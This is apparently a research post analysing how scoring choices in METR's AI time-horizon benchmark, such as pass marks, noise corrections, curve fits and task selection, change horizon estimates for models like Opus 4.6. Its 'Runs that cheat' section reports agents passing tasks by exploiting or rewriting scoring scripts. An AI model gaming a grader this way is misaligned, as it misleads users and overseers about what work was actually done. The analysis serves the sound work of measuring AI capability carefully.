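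METR suggests that Opus 4.6 scores high on RE-Bench because the tasks involve optimization, which it also does well elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the agent had memorized them.

Leaving tasks out shows what a stricter pass mark could do, but it doesn't test the mark itself, because it removes the good results without showing how close they were to being failures. If a task's observed success rate equals the curve's prediction, adding the task leaves the fit unchanged. A mark at which Opus 4.6 passed only about 48% of its RE-Bench runs would therefore give much the same horizon as dropping those tasks, a little over seven hours. A mark it passed less often would give a shorter one. If the agent clears the current marks by a wide margin, no plausible mark would lower the horizon that far, and the 12-hour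 estimate would hold.

Opus 4.5, by contrast, passed half its runs on the damaged language model task, so the pass mark sits in the middle of its scores and even a small change could alter whether some runs pass. A slightly easier mark might lengthen Opus 4.5's horizon without changing Opus 4.6's. That would make the step between the two agents look smaller and credit more of the improvement to the earlier one.

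### Other choices METR has tested

In a March 2026 note, METR estimated the effects of several other choices, mostly on the agents most sensitive to them. The table converts each effect into calendar time, using the doubling time of 131 days since 2023 that METR reported in January 2026. It also includes the raw-score check from 2025.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
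| Removing the penalty on the slope | up to 20% shorter | 42 days |
| Correcting for noise in human times | about 30% shorter, possibly 0–60% | 67 days |
| Using another reasonable curve | up to 35% shorter | 81 days |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 97 days |
| Fitting raw scores (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | nearly twice as long | about 130 days |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | 131 days |

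Some choices hardly matter. Dropping the family weights or the SWAA tasks changes the results by less than 10%, according to METR.

The correction for noisy human times is the least certain entry. METR can't remove the errors from its human times, so it adds more by multiplying the times by random factors. It refits the curve on 200 altered datasets at each noise level to see how the horizon changes as the noise grows, then extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this shortens the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others, so the extrapolation could be far off.

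These effects overlap, so an analyst can't add them up. A curve with one slope for all agents gives Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon to begin with, about 8 hours 20 minutes, and the noise correction shortens it by only another 6%. After correction, the four curves for which METR gives a result have 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Applying the correction to the private tasks alone reduces the horizon from METR's standard curve to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

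Under the shift formula with Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6, a stricter mark that lowered the average success rate near the horizon from 50% to 45% would shorten the horizon by about 28%. To cause that drop, the success rate on graded tasks would have to fall from 50% to 20% if only one in six tasks near the horizon is graded, or to 40% if half are. The effect of the mark therefore depends on how many HCAST tasks are graded, and that count is missing.

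METR's confidence intervals cover only part of this uncertainty. Some bootstrap resamples contain two RE-Bench tasks and others eight, so the interval reflects how much the estimate depends on those tasks. But the pass marks are the same in every resample. The 2025 paper's sensitivity analysis varies the tasks, runs, AI models, weights, slope penalty and human times, but lists no variation in the pass marks. If a mark is too lenient, the interval can be centred on the wrong value.

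### Runs that cheat

Scoring decisions affect horizons most when the agent gets its score by cheating. METR's June 2026 horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR labelled those runs. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 600 days of progress at the rate used above.

An invented task shows how much the labels can matter. An agent makes six runs, of which two pass honestly, two fail honestly, and two reach the pass mark by exploiting the scoring script. The success rate is 33% if the analyst counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if the analyst drops them, and 67% if the analyst counts them as passes. The corresponding odds of success are 0.5, 1 and 2. If all tasks near the horizon looked like this and the slope were 0.6, counting cheating as success would make the horizon about ten times as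 long as counting it as failure.

Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 and 270 hours, are also far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. No task in the suite takes people more than about 30 hours, so both figures depend on extending the curve past the longest task, where a small change in the slope changes the estimate a lot.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the work honestly, which matters to a user who wants the work done. It may understate ability, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to finish properly. Dropping the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when a task is too hard for them. Counting cheating as success measures only how often the script accepts the result.

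A run that rewrites the scoring script can get full marks, which pass at every threshold, so changing the pass mark doesn't solve this problem. Fitting raw scores doesn't solve it either, because the cheating run would enter the average as a 1. Someone has to decide how to score such a run before choosing a pass mark.

### Level and trend

Kwa and colleagues compare the effects of a change in level and a change in trend. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, roughly eight doublings short of one month of work (about 167 hours). At one doubling every 218 days, an agent would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If all horizons were half as long as METR estimates, that date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

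A pass mark that lengthens every agent's horizon by the same factor matters less, because the factor cancels when an analyst compares agents. The same is true of many conventions about human times. In its January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and it considers consistency most important.

A large difference in estimated horizons may delay a forecast only moderately. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculated the 80% horizon in two ways, once for a task of typical difficulty for its length and once averaged over all tasks of that length. The averaged horizons were about ten times shorter, but the projected date of a one-month 80% horizon was only 11 to 20 months later, depending on the growth curve. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a self-published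 reanalysis, Gulyas (2026) replaced METR's logistic curve with a flexible decreasing curve, and the doubling time rose only from 121 to 130 days.

The trend does change when a choice affects strong agents differently from weak ones. METR's old slope penalty tended to lengthen the horizons of strong agents and shorten those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth somewhat. METR found that the new task suite had a larger effect, cutting the original GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raising GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. The number of doublings between the two models rose from 4.7 to 5.9, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

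Pass marks can have the same kind of effect because graded tasks are more common among long ones. Suppose a more lenient mark would double an agent's horizon if all tasks near that horizon were graded and leave it unchanged if none were. Tasks near a five-minute horizon are all scored right or wrong, while those near a 12-hour horizon are all graded. The lenient mark therefore doubles only the 12-hour horizon. This raises the number of doublings between the two horizons from 7.2 to 8.2 and shortens a doubling time of 131 days to 115.

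That distortion ends once every task near the leading agents' horizons is graded. From then on, the lenient mark doubles each new horizon, and the doubling time returns to 131 days. A forecaster who fitted a line through the transition and extended it would overestimate future growth, while one who used only later agents would get the right rate from either mark. METR's suite may now be partway through such a transition, but nobody can tell how far without a count of graded tasks by length.

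The level still matters for claims about a single agent. The difference between a 12-hour and a seven-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is only about three months of progress on the trend, but the 12-hour estimate implies that the agent is more likely to pass a typical eight-hour task than fail it, and the seven-hour estimate implies the opposite.
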